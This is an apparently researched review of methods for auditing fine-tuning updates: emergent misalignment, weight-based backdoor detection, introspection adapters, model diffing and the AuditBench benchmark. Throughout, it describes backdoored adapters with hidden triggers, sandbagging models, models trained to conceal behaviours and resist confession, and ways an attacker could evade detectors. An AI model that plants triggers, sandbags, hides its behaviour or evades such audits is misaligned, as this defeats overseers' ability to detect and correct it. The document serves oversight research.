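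In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the rank-one experiment to test how robust the effect is. They attached one rank-one adapter to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with about 14 billion parameters, and trained it on risky financial advice. At regular intervals, they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes answers that don't make sense.

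The share of misaligned answers rose sharply once training on the risky advice began, so the central finding still held. Although the adapter adds only one direction, later layers can turn it into different answers on many subjects. The adapter with the lowest rank is also not necessarily the weakest. The researchers used a scaling factor of 256 for this adapter, as in the earlier experiments, compared with 64 for a rank-32 adapter.

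### What survives the criticism

The criticism in *An Emergent Mirage* is mainly about what happens after a model becomes misaligned. When Rao and colleagues trained the misaligned model on safe financial advice, it seemed to recover after only 40 examples, and it stayed aligned when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, which made the recovery look more lasting than it was. When the answers were of similar length, the recovered model could become misaligned again.

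Turner's team had reported that the direction of the adapter's weights turned sharply when the model became misaligned. Rao and colleagues also failed to confirm this. They found such turns throughout training, whether the model was getting better or worse, and the turns did not reliably coincide with changes in its answers. Someone watching only the adapter's weights would not have known when the model's behaviour changed.

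They also warn that an overseer who relied on a standard test could have approved the misaligned model. The model showed no strong effect on StrongReject, which tests whether a model complies with harmful requests. It gave harmful answers to harmless questions but handled harmful requests largely as before.

Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence overstates how robust emergent misalignment is, but they do not conclude that the effect is absent. Their study is narrow, with one base model, eight questions and mostly one training set. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*. They wrote aligned and misaligned answers to prompts on three topics (medicine, finance and sport), each with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). They trained adapters on the misaligned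 answers for one combination of topic and task at a time, and tested the resulting models on all twelve.

The effect appeared in models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. Versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were each trained on one of four kinds of prompt, which asked for either advice or critique in medicine or sports. Across all four kinds, the reported average rate of misaligned answers was 83.3%, compared with 6.7% for the original model. This average includes the kind of prompt on which each model was trained, but even if every answer of that kind was misaligned, the rate for the other three would still be about 78%.

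Misalignment spread more readily to a new topic than to a new task. A model trained to tutor badly in one subject tended to tutor badly in others and to give bad advice, but it was less likely to write misaligned critiques. Some prompts also left more room for harm than others. An open question about a risky investment allows a plausible but harmful answer, while a request to summarize a mathematical passage hardly does. Testing only with requests for summaries could therefore greatly underestimate the effect.

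The unevenness depends partly on the model as it was before the update. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's internal states on particular questions before narrow training to predict how aligned its answers to them would be afterwards. Askin and colleagues tested the effect of earlier training, using small models and an artificial language in which each task has two acceptable answers. They labelled one answer aligned and the other misaligned, and varied how often the misaligned answer appeared in the models' first round of training. When its share rose from 32.5% to 100%, the spread of misalignment to other topics after the same later training roughly doubled for the hardest task, from about 7% to 15%, but stayed between 15% and 18% for the easiest.

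Inspecting the training examples does not reliably show how far an update's effects will spread either. In another experiment, Askin and colleagues had a misaligned Llama model answer mathematics problems and trained an aligned copy of the original model on its answers. The copy's rate of misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to an average of 25.6%. Training on answers to more varied prompts raised it to 57.6%. The researchers had filtered out any answers that looked misaligned, so an overseer who read the remaining examples would probably have found nothing wrong with them.

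Training on aligned answers from almost any combination of topic and task reduced misalignment to nearly zero. This suggests that a developer can undo the damage without knowing which examples caused it. But the length effect in the financial experiment is a reason for caution, since a low rate of misalignment right after retraining does not show that the model would stay aligned through further updates.

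### How common is a wide spread?

These experiments show that an overseer cannot assume an update has only narrow effects just because it has the lowest possible rank or lies in a single matrix. Overseers also have no general size threshold below which an update is safe, although an unusually large change can be a useful warning among edits of the same type.

The experiments do not show that most small updates spread widely. The collapses that Yang and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2 came from well under 1% of the CounterFact statements, and ROME edits based on the ZsRE dataset caused none in GPT-J. When the researchers applied 107 ordinary ROME edits in a row to Llama-2-7B, its perplexity rose from 37.25 to about 37.5, and its PIQA accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. The model kept its general abilities, though those tests could have missed changes to individual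 facts.

The research on emergent misalignment provides even less evidence about ordinary updates, because the researchers chose harmful training data to produce the effect. To estimate how often it happens by accident, someone would have to test a representative sample of developers' actual updates, each on a wide range of questions. Without such an estimate, the overseer has no good reason to assume that the contractor's adapter for shorter answers has broken something, but also can't treat the adapter's small size as evidence that it hasn't.

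## Can an update's effects be read from its weights?

Other properties of an adapter's weights may be more informative than its size. An overseer might try to use them to learn whether the adapter is suspicious, what behaviour it adds, and what input triggers that behaviour. Researchers have had the most success flagging suspicious adapters and the least success finding triggers.

### Flagging a suspicious adapter

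A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model and appears only when the input contains a trigger. Anyone can upload an adapter with a backdoor to a public site such as Hugging Face. Running thousands of adapters on test inputs would be slow and could easily miss an unknown trigger.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses only an adapter's weights, without running the model. In the paper's example, a poisoned adapter makes a model write "HACKED" whenever the token "cf" appears.

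The detector uses the singular values of the update. Any update BA of rank r is a sum of r rank-one updates whose input directions are perpendicular to one another, as are their output directions. The singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_r, are the strengths of these rank-one updates. They depend only on the product BA, so they are the same whichever equivalent pair of A and B the adapter's file contains. The researchers calculated five statistics for each matrix.

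| Statistic | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | Strength of the strongest part |
| Frobenius norm | √(σ₁² + … + σ_r²) | Overall size of the update |
| Concentration | σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σ_r) | Share of the total strength in the strongest part |
| Entropy | −Σ πⱼ log πⱼ, where πⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σ_r) | How evenly the strength is spread |
| Kurtosis | Average of ((entry − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ | How much a few extreme entries stand out |

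Suppose one update has singular values of 9 and 1, and another has 5 and 5. The first has a concentration of 0.9 and an entropy of 0.33, while the second has a concentration of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69. The researchers expected poisoned adapters to be more like the first, because a backdoor often adds one simple rule linking a trigger to a response.

They calculated the five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in layer 21, which gave 20 numbers for each adapter. A logistic classifier turns these numbers into a score between 0 and 1:

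score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · z + b))

The list z contains the 20 numbers, rescaled to be comparable, and w has one weight for each. The researchers fitted w and b to adapters labelled as harmless or poisoned. They then used more labelled adapters to set a threshold between the highest harmless score and the lowest poisoned one. The detector flags any adapter that scores above the threshold.

A separate detector was built for each of three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, using 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters each time. Each detector then correctly classified all 100 new adapters it was tested on, 50 harmless and 50 poisoned.

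A flag does not reveal what an adapter does, because an adapter that inserts a word could get the same score as one that promises refunds. A low score is also no evidence against unintended side effects, since the researchers trained the classifier only to recognize backdoors.

### How new were the test adapters?

The test adapters closely resembled the ones the researchers used to build the detector. The harmless test adapters came from four of the eight datasets used for the harmless training adapters. The poisoned ones had the same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", and the same range of poisoning rates, from 1% to 5% of the training examples. Only the random seeds, which determine the chance elements of training, differed.

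The experiment therefore shows that the detector can recognize new adapters trained in a familiar way, but not how it would handle a new trigger, a new kind of harmful response, or a harmless adapter trained on unfamiliar data. The contractor's adapter for shorter answers would be an example of the last case. If it adds one simple behavior, its singular values might be as concentrated as those of a backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues list testing on adapters that differ more from the training adapters as future work.

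Even for familiar recipes, 50 harmless adapters are too few to establish a very low false-alarm rate. With no false alarms in 50 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a site that screened 10,000 harmless adapters would flag about 580 of them.

The statistic that best detected a backdoor also varied from model to model. The researchers scored each statistic alone on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Kurtosis was best in Llama, at 0.979, concentration in Qwen, at 0.832, and entropy in Gemma, at 0.823. The Frobenius norm was little better than chance in all three, at 0.57 to 0.61. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), however, reports that simple measures of size perfectly separated poisoned from clean adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B. That study used 196 matrices from across the model instead of four from one layer, so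 the results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that the evidence of a backdoor depends partly on how the adapter was made and which matrices the detector covers.

The method would have less information to use on the smallest adapters. A rank-one update has only one non-zero singular value, so its concentration is always 1, its entropy is always 0, and its Frobenius norm equals σ₁. Four of the five statistics would therefore give no information beyond the size of the update. The researchers tested only ranks between 8 and 32, and in that range rank mattered less than the choice of layer.

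They also assumed that the attacker does not know about the detector. An attacker who did could train the adapter to spread its effect over more directions, though this might make the backdoor less reliable. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that for some classes of model, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can reveal a planted behaviour even with full access to the weights. Their proof does not cover language models, so better detectors for adapters remain possible.

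### Training a model to describe its own update

Occasionally, the weights do reveal a behaviour directly. For some of the Llama adapters, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues listed the 20 tokens that best matched the strongest output direction of one attention update, then looked for tokens related to "hack". The first such token appeared at an average position of 4.75 in adapters trained with 5% poisoned examples and 20.35 in those trained with 1%, where 21 meant that no such token was on the list. Producing a fixed word is one of the easiest behaviours to find this way, and the researchers knew which word to look for. An adapter that makes a model promise refunds might not favour any particular word.

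Goel and colleagues instead train the model to describe the update in ordinary language, a method they call Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT). The training requires many updates with known effects, so they made 4,760 rank-one adapters like the one that makes the model bring up basketball after a secret code.

To make each adapter, the researchers chose a topic and a three-digit code. They had GPT-4o mini answer 270 questions in the style of a big fan of the topic, then trained the adapter to produce those answers when the code was present. They also trained it to keep the model's output close to the original model's when the code was wrong or missing. At the researchers' rates, training all 4,760 adapters for Qwen3-4B would cost about $77, excluding the cost of writing the examples.

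They set aside 100 adapters for testing and used the other 4,660 to train a second adapter of rank 16, the DIT adapter. At each step, they attached one of the topic adapters and the DIT adapter to the base model together and asked, "What topic were you trained on?" They then adjusted only the DIT adapter to make the right answer more likely. If M is the base model, Δᵢ a topic adapter, A the DIT adapter, q the question and yᵢ the correct topic, training minimizes:

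L(A) = −(1/n) Σ log P(yᵢ | q), with P given by the model M + Δᵢ + A

The question and the DIT adapter are the same for every update, so the model can't use them to distinguish one topic from another. Only Δᵢ varies, so training favours an adapter that makes the model draw its answer from whatever Δᵢ has changed.

The researchers tested the finished DIT adapter by attaching it alongside each of the 100 topic adapters it had not been trained with. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for its similarity to the real topic. The answer "Jazz Education" scored 3 when the topic was "Jazz Documentaries", and "Looping" scored 2 when it was "The Möbius Strip". The table shows the average scores for Qwen3-4B.

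| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ask the updated model directly | 1.21 |
| Guess from its answers to 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 |
| Ask directly, with the correct code | 3.28 |
| Guess from 20 answers, with the correct code | 4.73 |
| DIT, without the code | 4.76 |

DIT did as well as asking 20 questions with the secret code, and 87 of its 100 answers got the top score. The researchers also gave an agent based on GPT-5.1 access to both the original and the updated model, but without the code it did badly even after 100 queries.

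This is strong evidence that someone with access to the model can learn a hidden behaviour without first triggering it. But DIT runs the updated model, and Goel and colleagues leave open whether it mainly interprets the weights or the internal states they produce. They also plotted how large the topic adapters' changes were in each part of the network. The patterns varied, which suggests that DIT does not simply find the answer at one fixed location.

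### From one kind of behaviour to another

The test adapters had new topics but were otherwise the same kind of update as the training adapters. To see whether DIT worked on a different kind, Goel and colleagues trained 8,860 adapters on invented news stories. Each adapter learned from 100 stories about one event, none of which stated the headline outright. A second DIT adapter, trained on most of these adapters, had to supply the headline. It scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B, better than the 3.65 from having the updated model write a story and then summarizing it.

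However, neither DIT adapter could describe the kind of update the other was trained on. The one trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 on news adapters, and the one trained on news scored 1.22 on hidden topics. Asking the updated models directly scored 1.00 and 1.21, respectively. An overseer would therefore need to know what kind of change an update contained before choosing a DIT adapter to describe it.

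The method was less sensitive to the form of the update. A DIT adapter trained only on rank-one updates worked about as well on rank-64 updates. On updates that changed every parameter, it scored 4.58 for Gemma3-4B but only 2.75 for Qwen3-4B.

Goel and colleagues thought that more varied training might help. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried this with a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. The models they used for training included some that played harmful roles, followed crude rules of thumb, or showed an odd habit only rarely. For most tests they used nearly 600 models of six kinds. They trained a single introspection adapter to make all these models describe their own behaviour, then trained it further to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones.

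This adapter did transfer to some unfamiliar updates. Shenoy and colleagues applied it to AuditBench, a set of 56 models whose makers had trained them not to admit their hidden behaviours. For 50 of the 56, at least some answers correctly described the hidden behaviour, though the models did not necessarily describe it reliably. An automated investigator using the adapter made ten guesses about each model, and at least one was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool.

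The size of the model seems to matter more than the variety of training examples. In Qwen3-14B, using seven kinds of training behaviour instead of one raised the rate of correct descriptions from 20.5% to 64.4% for new behaviours of familiar kinds. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five kinds and then levelled off. Shenoy and colleagues consider the larger model the most important of their changes to DIT.

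A model with many related behaviours is harder to describe. The researchers also tested a model trained to exploit 52 known biases in an automated system for scoring answers. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of these behaviours, compared with 2 without it. But its answers never mentioned the aim behind all of them, which was to get high scores.

### False reports

Introspection adapters also describe behaviours that a model does not have. Shenoy and colleagues report a high rate of these false positives, often copied from the training set. The problem was especially severe when they applied the introspection adapter to the base model, with no update attached. An overseer who used one to check the adapter for shorter answers might therefore receive a confident account of a planted behaviour even if the contractor had planted nothing.

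They measured false reports most directly for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. They used two sandbagging models from the UK AI Security Institute that ten other detection methods had failed to identify reliably. With the adapter attached, 33.0% of these models' answers claimed some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that did not sandbag.

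The difference is useful evidence, but a single claim of sandbagging is weak evidence on its own. If 1% of models sandbag, one claim raises the probability that a model is sandbagging to only about 2%, because most of the claims come from the far larger number of models that don't. Asking a model many questions would give a more accurate estimate of how often it makes this claim. But the researchers caution that the rate may vary among models that don't sandbag, and they had no harmless fine-tuned version of Llama-3.3-70B for comparison.

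Narrower questions had more success. In another experiment, an adapter trained to answer yes or no when asked whether a model had a particular behaviour was right more than 90% of the time. This could help an overseer with a specific worry, such as improper refunds, though the experiment does not show how well the adapter would work on unfamiliar kinds of update.

An overseer can dismiss a false report more easily if they can test it. If an adapter supposedly makes a model promise refunds, the overseer can ask for a refund and see whether the model promises one. But if the supposed behaviour depends on a trigger, an honest answer to that request doesn't show that the report is false, so the overseer also needs to know the trigger.

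### Finding the trigger

DIT failed to find triggers. Goel and colleagues used the same topic adapters as before, but trained the DIT adapter to give the three-digit trigger code instead of the topic. It gave the correct code in 0 of 100 cases on each of five models.

With 1,000 possible codes, random guessing would average 0.5 successes in 500 attempts and would produce none about 61% of the time. The method therefore did no better than chance, even though another DIT adapter could name the topics of the same updates almost perfectly.

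The researchers suggest that finding a trigger may be harder in principle than naming a behaviour. They compare the update to a short program that applies SHA-256 to its input and returns "yes" if the result matches a stored string, and "no" otherwise. SHA-256 is a standard hash function, which scrambles an input into a fixed-length string that nobody knows how to reverse efficiently. Anyone who reads the code can see that "yes" is a possible output, but they could find an input that produces it only by reversing the function or trying inputs until one worked.

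In the analogy, "yes" stands for the hidden topic and the input stands for the code. The model already has a way to produce the topic, so a DIT adapter only needs to set off something like that behaviour. Stating the code would require reversing whatever part of the network detects it. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly speculative. Nobody designed the adapter's trigger detector to be irreversible, so it may be much easier to reverse than a hash function.

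A result from introspection adapters suggests another possible reason. Shenoy and colleagues made nine models that answered harmful requests if the requests and answers were in a cipher. They had another model condense the adapter's output into five guesses about each model. In 57.8% of runs, at least one guess correctly described the model's willingness to comply with harmful requests, but the adapter never mentioned a cipher. The researchers point out that the cipher names appeared only in users' messages, and training had taught the models to write only the replies. The same may be true of the three-digit codes, since training taught the model to respond to a code but not to produce one.

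The adapter can also report the wrong condition. For the two sandbagging models, it often described a condition copied from its training examples, such as answering questions about current events incorrectly unless the user gave a password. Neither model worked that way. An overseer who checked the report by asking about current events with and without a password would probably find nothing and might dismiss a real problem.

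Guessing the trigger is not a practical alternative. Someone who tries 20 of the 1,000 possible three-digit codes has a 2% chance of including the right one. The chance of discovering the behaviour is lower, because the correct code does not always bring out the topic. These odds also assume the tester already knows that the trigger is a three-digit code after the words "Your SEP code is", in which case they could try all 1,000 codes.

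Without that knowledge, a tester faces a practically unlimited number of possible triggers. Goel and colleagues also hid topics behind a zero-width space, an invisible character that few testers would think to try. DIT still named the topics well, scoring 4.66 with the character at the start of the message and 4.58 with it in a random position, although its training had included only numerical codes. An overseer could therefore learn that an update makes a model bring up basketball without learning what triggers it.

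Knowing the behaviour may make the search for the trigger easier. Goel and colleagues note that automated searches have had promising results in competitions where the target behaviour was known. They suggest combining such searches with DIT, which could identify that behaviour.

### Changes that nobody planted

Even if the contractor's adapter contains no backdoor, the overseer still has to check for side effects, such as whether training the model to give shorter answers has also made it more willing to help with fraud. DIT and introspection adapters are trained on updates whose makers chose the behaviour in advance, so the correct answer is always known. To train them on side effects, someone would first have to measure those effects.

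In August 2026, *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* reported a test on 213 adapters that people had uploaded to Hugging Face for their own purposes. The researchers ran the models with and without each adapter on 1,523 prompts from safety tests, in 13 categories such as cyberattacks and fraud. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how far it complied with a harmful request. The researchers used the change in average score to judge whether the adapter had made the model safer, riskier or about the same in each category.

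The researchers then trained introspection adapters to report these changes. A standard introspection adapter receives only the input to each layer, and the model adds the introspection adapter's output to that of the adapter being examined. They also built a version that receives the original weights' output and the examined adapter's contribution separately, so it can compare them.

The table shows how often each method correctly classified adapters outside its training data as "safer", "unchanged" or "riskier". The probe uses the model's internal states. The last method always gives the most common answer in its training data.

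| Base model and safety categories | New version | Standard version | Probe | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, familiar | 72.6% | 71.6% | 66.4% | 64.6% |
| Gemma3-12B, familiar | 60.6% | 52.7% | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, new | 56.3% | 47.0% | 45.0% | 48.4% |
| Gemma3-12B, new | 51.9% | 43.6% | 47.1% | 51.0% |

For new adapters in new categories, only the new version beat the constant answer, by 7.9 points on Qwen and 0.9 on Gemma. The test set held only about a tenth of the 213 adapters, divided between the two base models, so a one-point difference means very little. Some of the new version's accuracy on Gemma probably came from favouring the most common answer. With the three possible answers weighted equally, it scored 26.3, compared with 36.7 for the standard version.

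The probe remained competitive overall. When the adapters were familiar and only the categories were new, it did slightly better on average than either introspection adapter. The researchers conclude that the classification results alone do not show a clear practical advantage for introspection. But an introspection adapter can describe what changed, which a probe can't do, and its descriptions were much better than those the updated models gave without the adapter.

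To find which parts of the network determined the answer, the researchers also paired an uploaded adapter that had made the model safer with one that had made it riskier, and copied internal values from one run to the other. The values that most affected the choice between "safer" and "riskier" were the outputs of the original weights in late MLP blocks. The uploaded adapters had left these weights unchanged, though they still affected the outputs through earlier layers. Much of the computation behind even a correct report therefore takes place in weights that are missing from the diff.

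The researchers see this kind of self-report as a quick first check before full safety tests. They give the example of a developer who trains a customer-support model on ordinary conversations and wonders whether it has become less likely to refuse harmful requests. Such a check could help a site that has thousands of adapters to screen. But the company with one adapter for shorter answers can run the safety tests itself, and the model's self-report would be wrong almost half the time at the accuracy reported for new adapters in new categories.

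## What does comparing the model before and after the update reveal?

Running the old and new models on the same text shows how the update acts on a real input, which the weight diff can't show. Any difference in their internal states or outputs already includes what the unchanged weights do with the change, so researchers don't have to work that out from the diff. This kind of comparison is called model diffing. Unlike Diff Interpretation Tuning and introspection adapters, most forms of it don't require a collection of updates with known effects, but they do require the old model and someone to choose the texts.

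A model's internal states may shift even when it writes the same words as before, so comparing those states on each text can reveal more than comparing only the answers.

### Averaging over unrelated text

For some fine-tuned models, almost any text will do. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow subject shifts a model's internal states even on text about something else. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), runs both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. It takes the residual stream vector from the middle layer at each of the first five tokens and averages the differences. For token position j:

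δ̄ⱼ = average over all texts of (h_new,ⱼ − h_old,ⱼ)

Differences that depend on a text's subject tend to cancel out in the average, but a shift that the update makes on nearly every text remains.

The researchers interpreted the resulting vectors mainly with two techniques, Patchscope and steering. Patchscope inserts a scaled copy of the vector into a prompt of repeated words and records which tokens the model assigns the highest probability. Steering adds a multiple of the vector to every token's stream while the model answers ordinary requests. The researchers used the largest multiple that still gave coherent answers.

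One model had learned to give risky financial advice. Patchscope turned the average shift in its activations into tokens such as "stocks" and "investments". When steered with that shift and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model promoted high-growth stocks instead.

Another model came to favour cats after training only on sequences of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning. An overseer reading the training data would have found no mention of cats, but the average shift on unrelated text gave tokens including "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the steered model's barista joke included cats. The study included only one such model because no other openly available one had reliably acquired the intended preference.

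The researchers applied ADL to 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned harmful advice that led to emergent misalignment, six played a guessing game in which they hid a word, and the last was the model that favoured cats. An agent based on GPT-5 then had to describe what each model had been trained to do. Another model graded these descriptions from 1 to 5. A 2 generally required the broad subject, and a 4 required specific details.

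| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

With ADL results and five prompts, the agent identified the broad objective more than twice as often as the best chat-only agent, and the details about 30 times as often. The second ratio is imprecise because the chat-only agent hardly ever identified the details, but the gap is still large.

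The chat-only agents could also send each prompt to both the old and the new model. Access to the old model was not enough, because the agents didn't know what to ask about. For the cat preference, the ADL results were so clear that the agent identified it without sending any prompts.

### Why the traces are so clear

Minder and colleagues warn that these results may depend on how researchers make model organisms. The training documents are all about the same subject, so the model can predict them better by always favoring that subject. This is a form of overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to its training data.

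To test this explanation, they replaced the part of the new model's internal state that lies along the average shift with the corresponding part of the old model's:

h̃ = P h_old + (I − P) h_new, where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

The matrix P keeps the part of a vector along δ̄, and I − P keeps the rest. After the replacement, all three tested models became worse at predicting their training documents. The Llama and Qwen models also became better at predicting ordinary text, as we would expect if the shift were overfitting. The Gemma model became slightly worse at it, but replacing unrelated directions had a similar effect.

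Mixing only 4,000 samples of ordinary text into the 40,000 training documents about the false facts made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The mixing also made a small Llama model learn the false facts less well, so there was less for ADL to find. The other models retained more of what they had learned, even as the traces faded.

Training a model for general conversation, which uses much more varied data, left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues conclude that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic stand-ins for more broadly trained ones. The 91% success rate therefore applies to updates with unusually uniform training data, and most of the advantage could disappear on a broader update.

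A clear trace is useful evidence for the overseer, but the lack of one is not reassuring, because the contractor could have removed most of the trace unintentionally by mixing ordinary text into the training for shorter answers. Averaging over texts can also hide rare effects, as it does with gradients.

### Comparing output scores

*Diff Mining* presents a simpler method that can pick up weaker traces. It compares the scores that the two models give each possible next token. For a token v after a text x, it calculates:

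Δᵛ(x) = new model's score for v − old model's score for v

With the recommended settings, the method compares the two models' token scores at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. It lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, then counts how often each token appears across all the lists. An update may raise the score of "cake" slightly but leave the model unlikely to write it. Someone reading the model's answers would see no difference, but the same small rise at thousands of positions puts "cake" near the top of the count. The method needs only output scores, so it also works when a developer does not share a model's internal states, as long as both models divide text into the same tokens.

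The researchers compared Diff Mining with ADL on models trained on false facts about baking, mixed with up to twice as much ordinary text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens in every mixture and helped an investigating agent more. However, the comparison covered only one family of models, each with 1.7 billion parameters. It also used a version of ADL that passes the average shift through the model's output layer, a method Minder and colleagues had found less effective than Patchscope.

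A harder case was a version of Llama-3.3-70B that had learned 52 false beliefs about what automated scoring systems prefer, and had then learned to hide them. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate" matched the belief that recipes score better with chocolate in them, and "Kotlin" matched the belief that the systems penalize one feature of code in that programming language. The most frequent token was "AI", the beliefs' common theme.

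These tokens are only clues, and the researchers already knew the beliefs when they matched the tokens to them. An overseer without a list of the beliefs would find "Kotlin" among digits and chemical elements, and would have to work out how the model now handled it differently.

The results also depended on which texts were used. Multilingual text produced colour words, which matched a belief that answers in Spanish score better if they mention a colour. Mathematics problems produced "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities. An overseer worried about refunds should therefore include customers' messages about refunds among the texts.

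A second version of the method groups tokens whose scores tend to rise together. In a model trained on both baking and computer code, it separated the two subjects. It also found a group of words in capital letters, apparently from the headings of the training documents.

Diff Mining also revealed an unplanned change. Many of the models trained on a mixture of baking text and ordinary web text gave higher scores to pornographic words. The researchers suggest that earlier training had suppressed these words and that the web text brought them back.

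### Features in one model but not the other

A crosscoder breaks the models' internal states down into smaller parts. It builds on the sparse autoencoder, which learns a long list of directions, called features, and reconstructs each internal state by adding up a few of them. A crosscoder learns a single list for two models, with a separate direction in each model for every feature. The lengths of the two directions indicate which model uses the feature:

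R = ‖d_new‖ / (‖d_new‖ + ‖d_old‖)

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature about equally, and a value near 1 means that it belongs almost entirely to the new model.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) explain that standard crosscoders tend to miss concepts that only one model has, because training favours features that help to reconstruct both models at once. They reserved some features for each model alone. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, this recovered more of the concepts unique to one model, but usually also produced more false positives. They consider the extra false positives acceptable in a safety audit, where missing a real difference is worse than checking a false one.

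Their method can also compare models with different designs, which would matter if a supplier replaced a model instead of updating it. In one comparison, it found a feature in a Qwen model for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in a Llama model for claims of American superiority. But someone still has to decide which features matter. In a post about the same project, Anthropic warns that a single comparison can produce thousands of features unique to one model.

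Small updates need a more sensitive method. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a term to the training that measures how well the features account for the difference between the models:

L_Δ = ‖(h_new − h_old) − (D_new − D_old)z‖²

The matrices D_new and D_old hold each model's feature directions, and z records how active each feature is. For this term, the researchers set the shared features in z to zero, so only the other features can explain the difference. They also had each model answer ordinary prompts and ran both models on the answers, which gave the crosscoder more text on which the models differ.

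The researchers tested the method on ten narrowly trained models of the same four types that Minder and colleagues had used. In all ten, they found a feature that matched the training and affected the model's behaviour when they strengthened or weakened it. Older crosscoders succeeded on at most six. When the researchers compared a model with an identical copy of itself, every R fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce a false difference.

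In the models with emergent misalignment, one feature controlled harmful advice and another controlled refusals. Weakening the refusal feature made a model comply with dangerous requests. Strengthening the harmful-advice feature in the original model also produced harmful advice, which suggests that the update made an existing feature more active. Steering the model this way can't prove that on its own, though, because it may act through a pathway that is normally inactive.

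The method did less well on the model that favoured cats. Its feature responded to cat words and number sequences, but changing it had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. Kassem and colleagues normally included the model's fine-tuning data, which an overseer may not have, when they trained the crosscoder. They report that leaving it out made no important difference.

Some apparent differences come from the crosscoder's own training. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test on artificial data in which shared and exclusive features seemed to differ in how often they were active. The gap appeared when the crosscoder had 1,024 features for 700 underlying factors, and disappeared when it had 4,096 for 450.

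Researchers can also mistakenly attribute a feature to the new weights when it came from the new text used to study them. Barez and colleagues describe a way to separate the two. Researchers start with a sparse autoencoder trained on the old model and continue training it in stages. They first change only the text, then only the model, and finally use the new model with the new text. If a feature changes when only the text is new, the update can't have caused that change.

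### Auditing without the original model

An overseer who has only the new model can't make any of these comparisons. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an automated investigator does in that position. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to programming problems. Shenoy and colleagues later tested introspection adapters on the same models.

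The researchers trained four versions of Llama-3.3-70B for each behaviour. They taught the behaviour with either sample conversations or 40,000 invented documents about a model that behaved that way. They then trained the models not to confess by having them imitate answers that revealed nothing, and in two of the four versions they also penalized answers that confessed.

The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool before making ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right. None of its tools gave it access to the original model, so AuditBench does not measure how much model diffing would have helped.

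With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The three most useful tools all had a second model write many varied prompts:

| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continue a piece of text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Continue an answer whose opening words are fixed | 51.6% |

When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than chat. Tools that examined internal states helped less, and some made results worse. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often falsely admitted to misconduct. The best rate is close to the one Shenoy and colleagues reported with an introspection adapter, though the two may not be directly comparable, since Sheshadri's team retrained some of the models.

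The investigator's success depended at least as much on how a model had been trained as on the choice of tool. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded an average of 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and then imitated discreet answers, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and then been penalized for confessing. On the second group, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 did worse than chat.

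Having a model write the user's messages sometimes revealed a trigger. For example, some models had learned to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. When asked to write as the user, the model invented people who said they worked there. The investigator then tested how the model treated staff from different companies. For a version trained on conversations, this exposed the favouritism in 14 of 16 attempts. That training had taught the model to write only the assistant's replies, so a model can sometimes reproduce a trigger from messages it was not trained to write.

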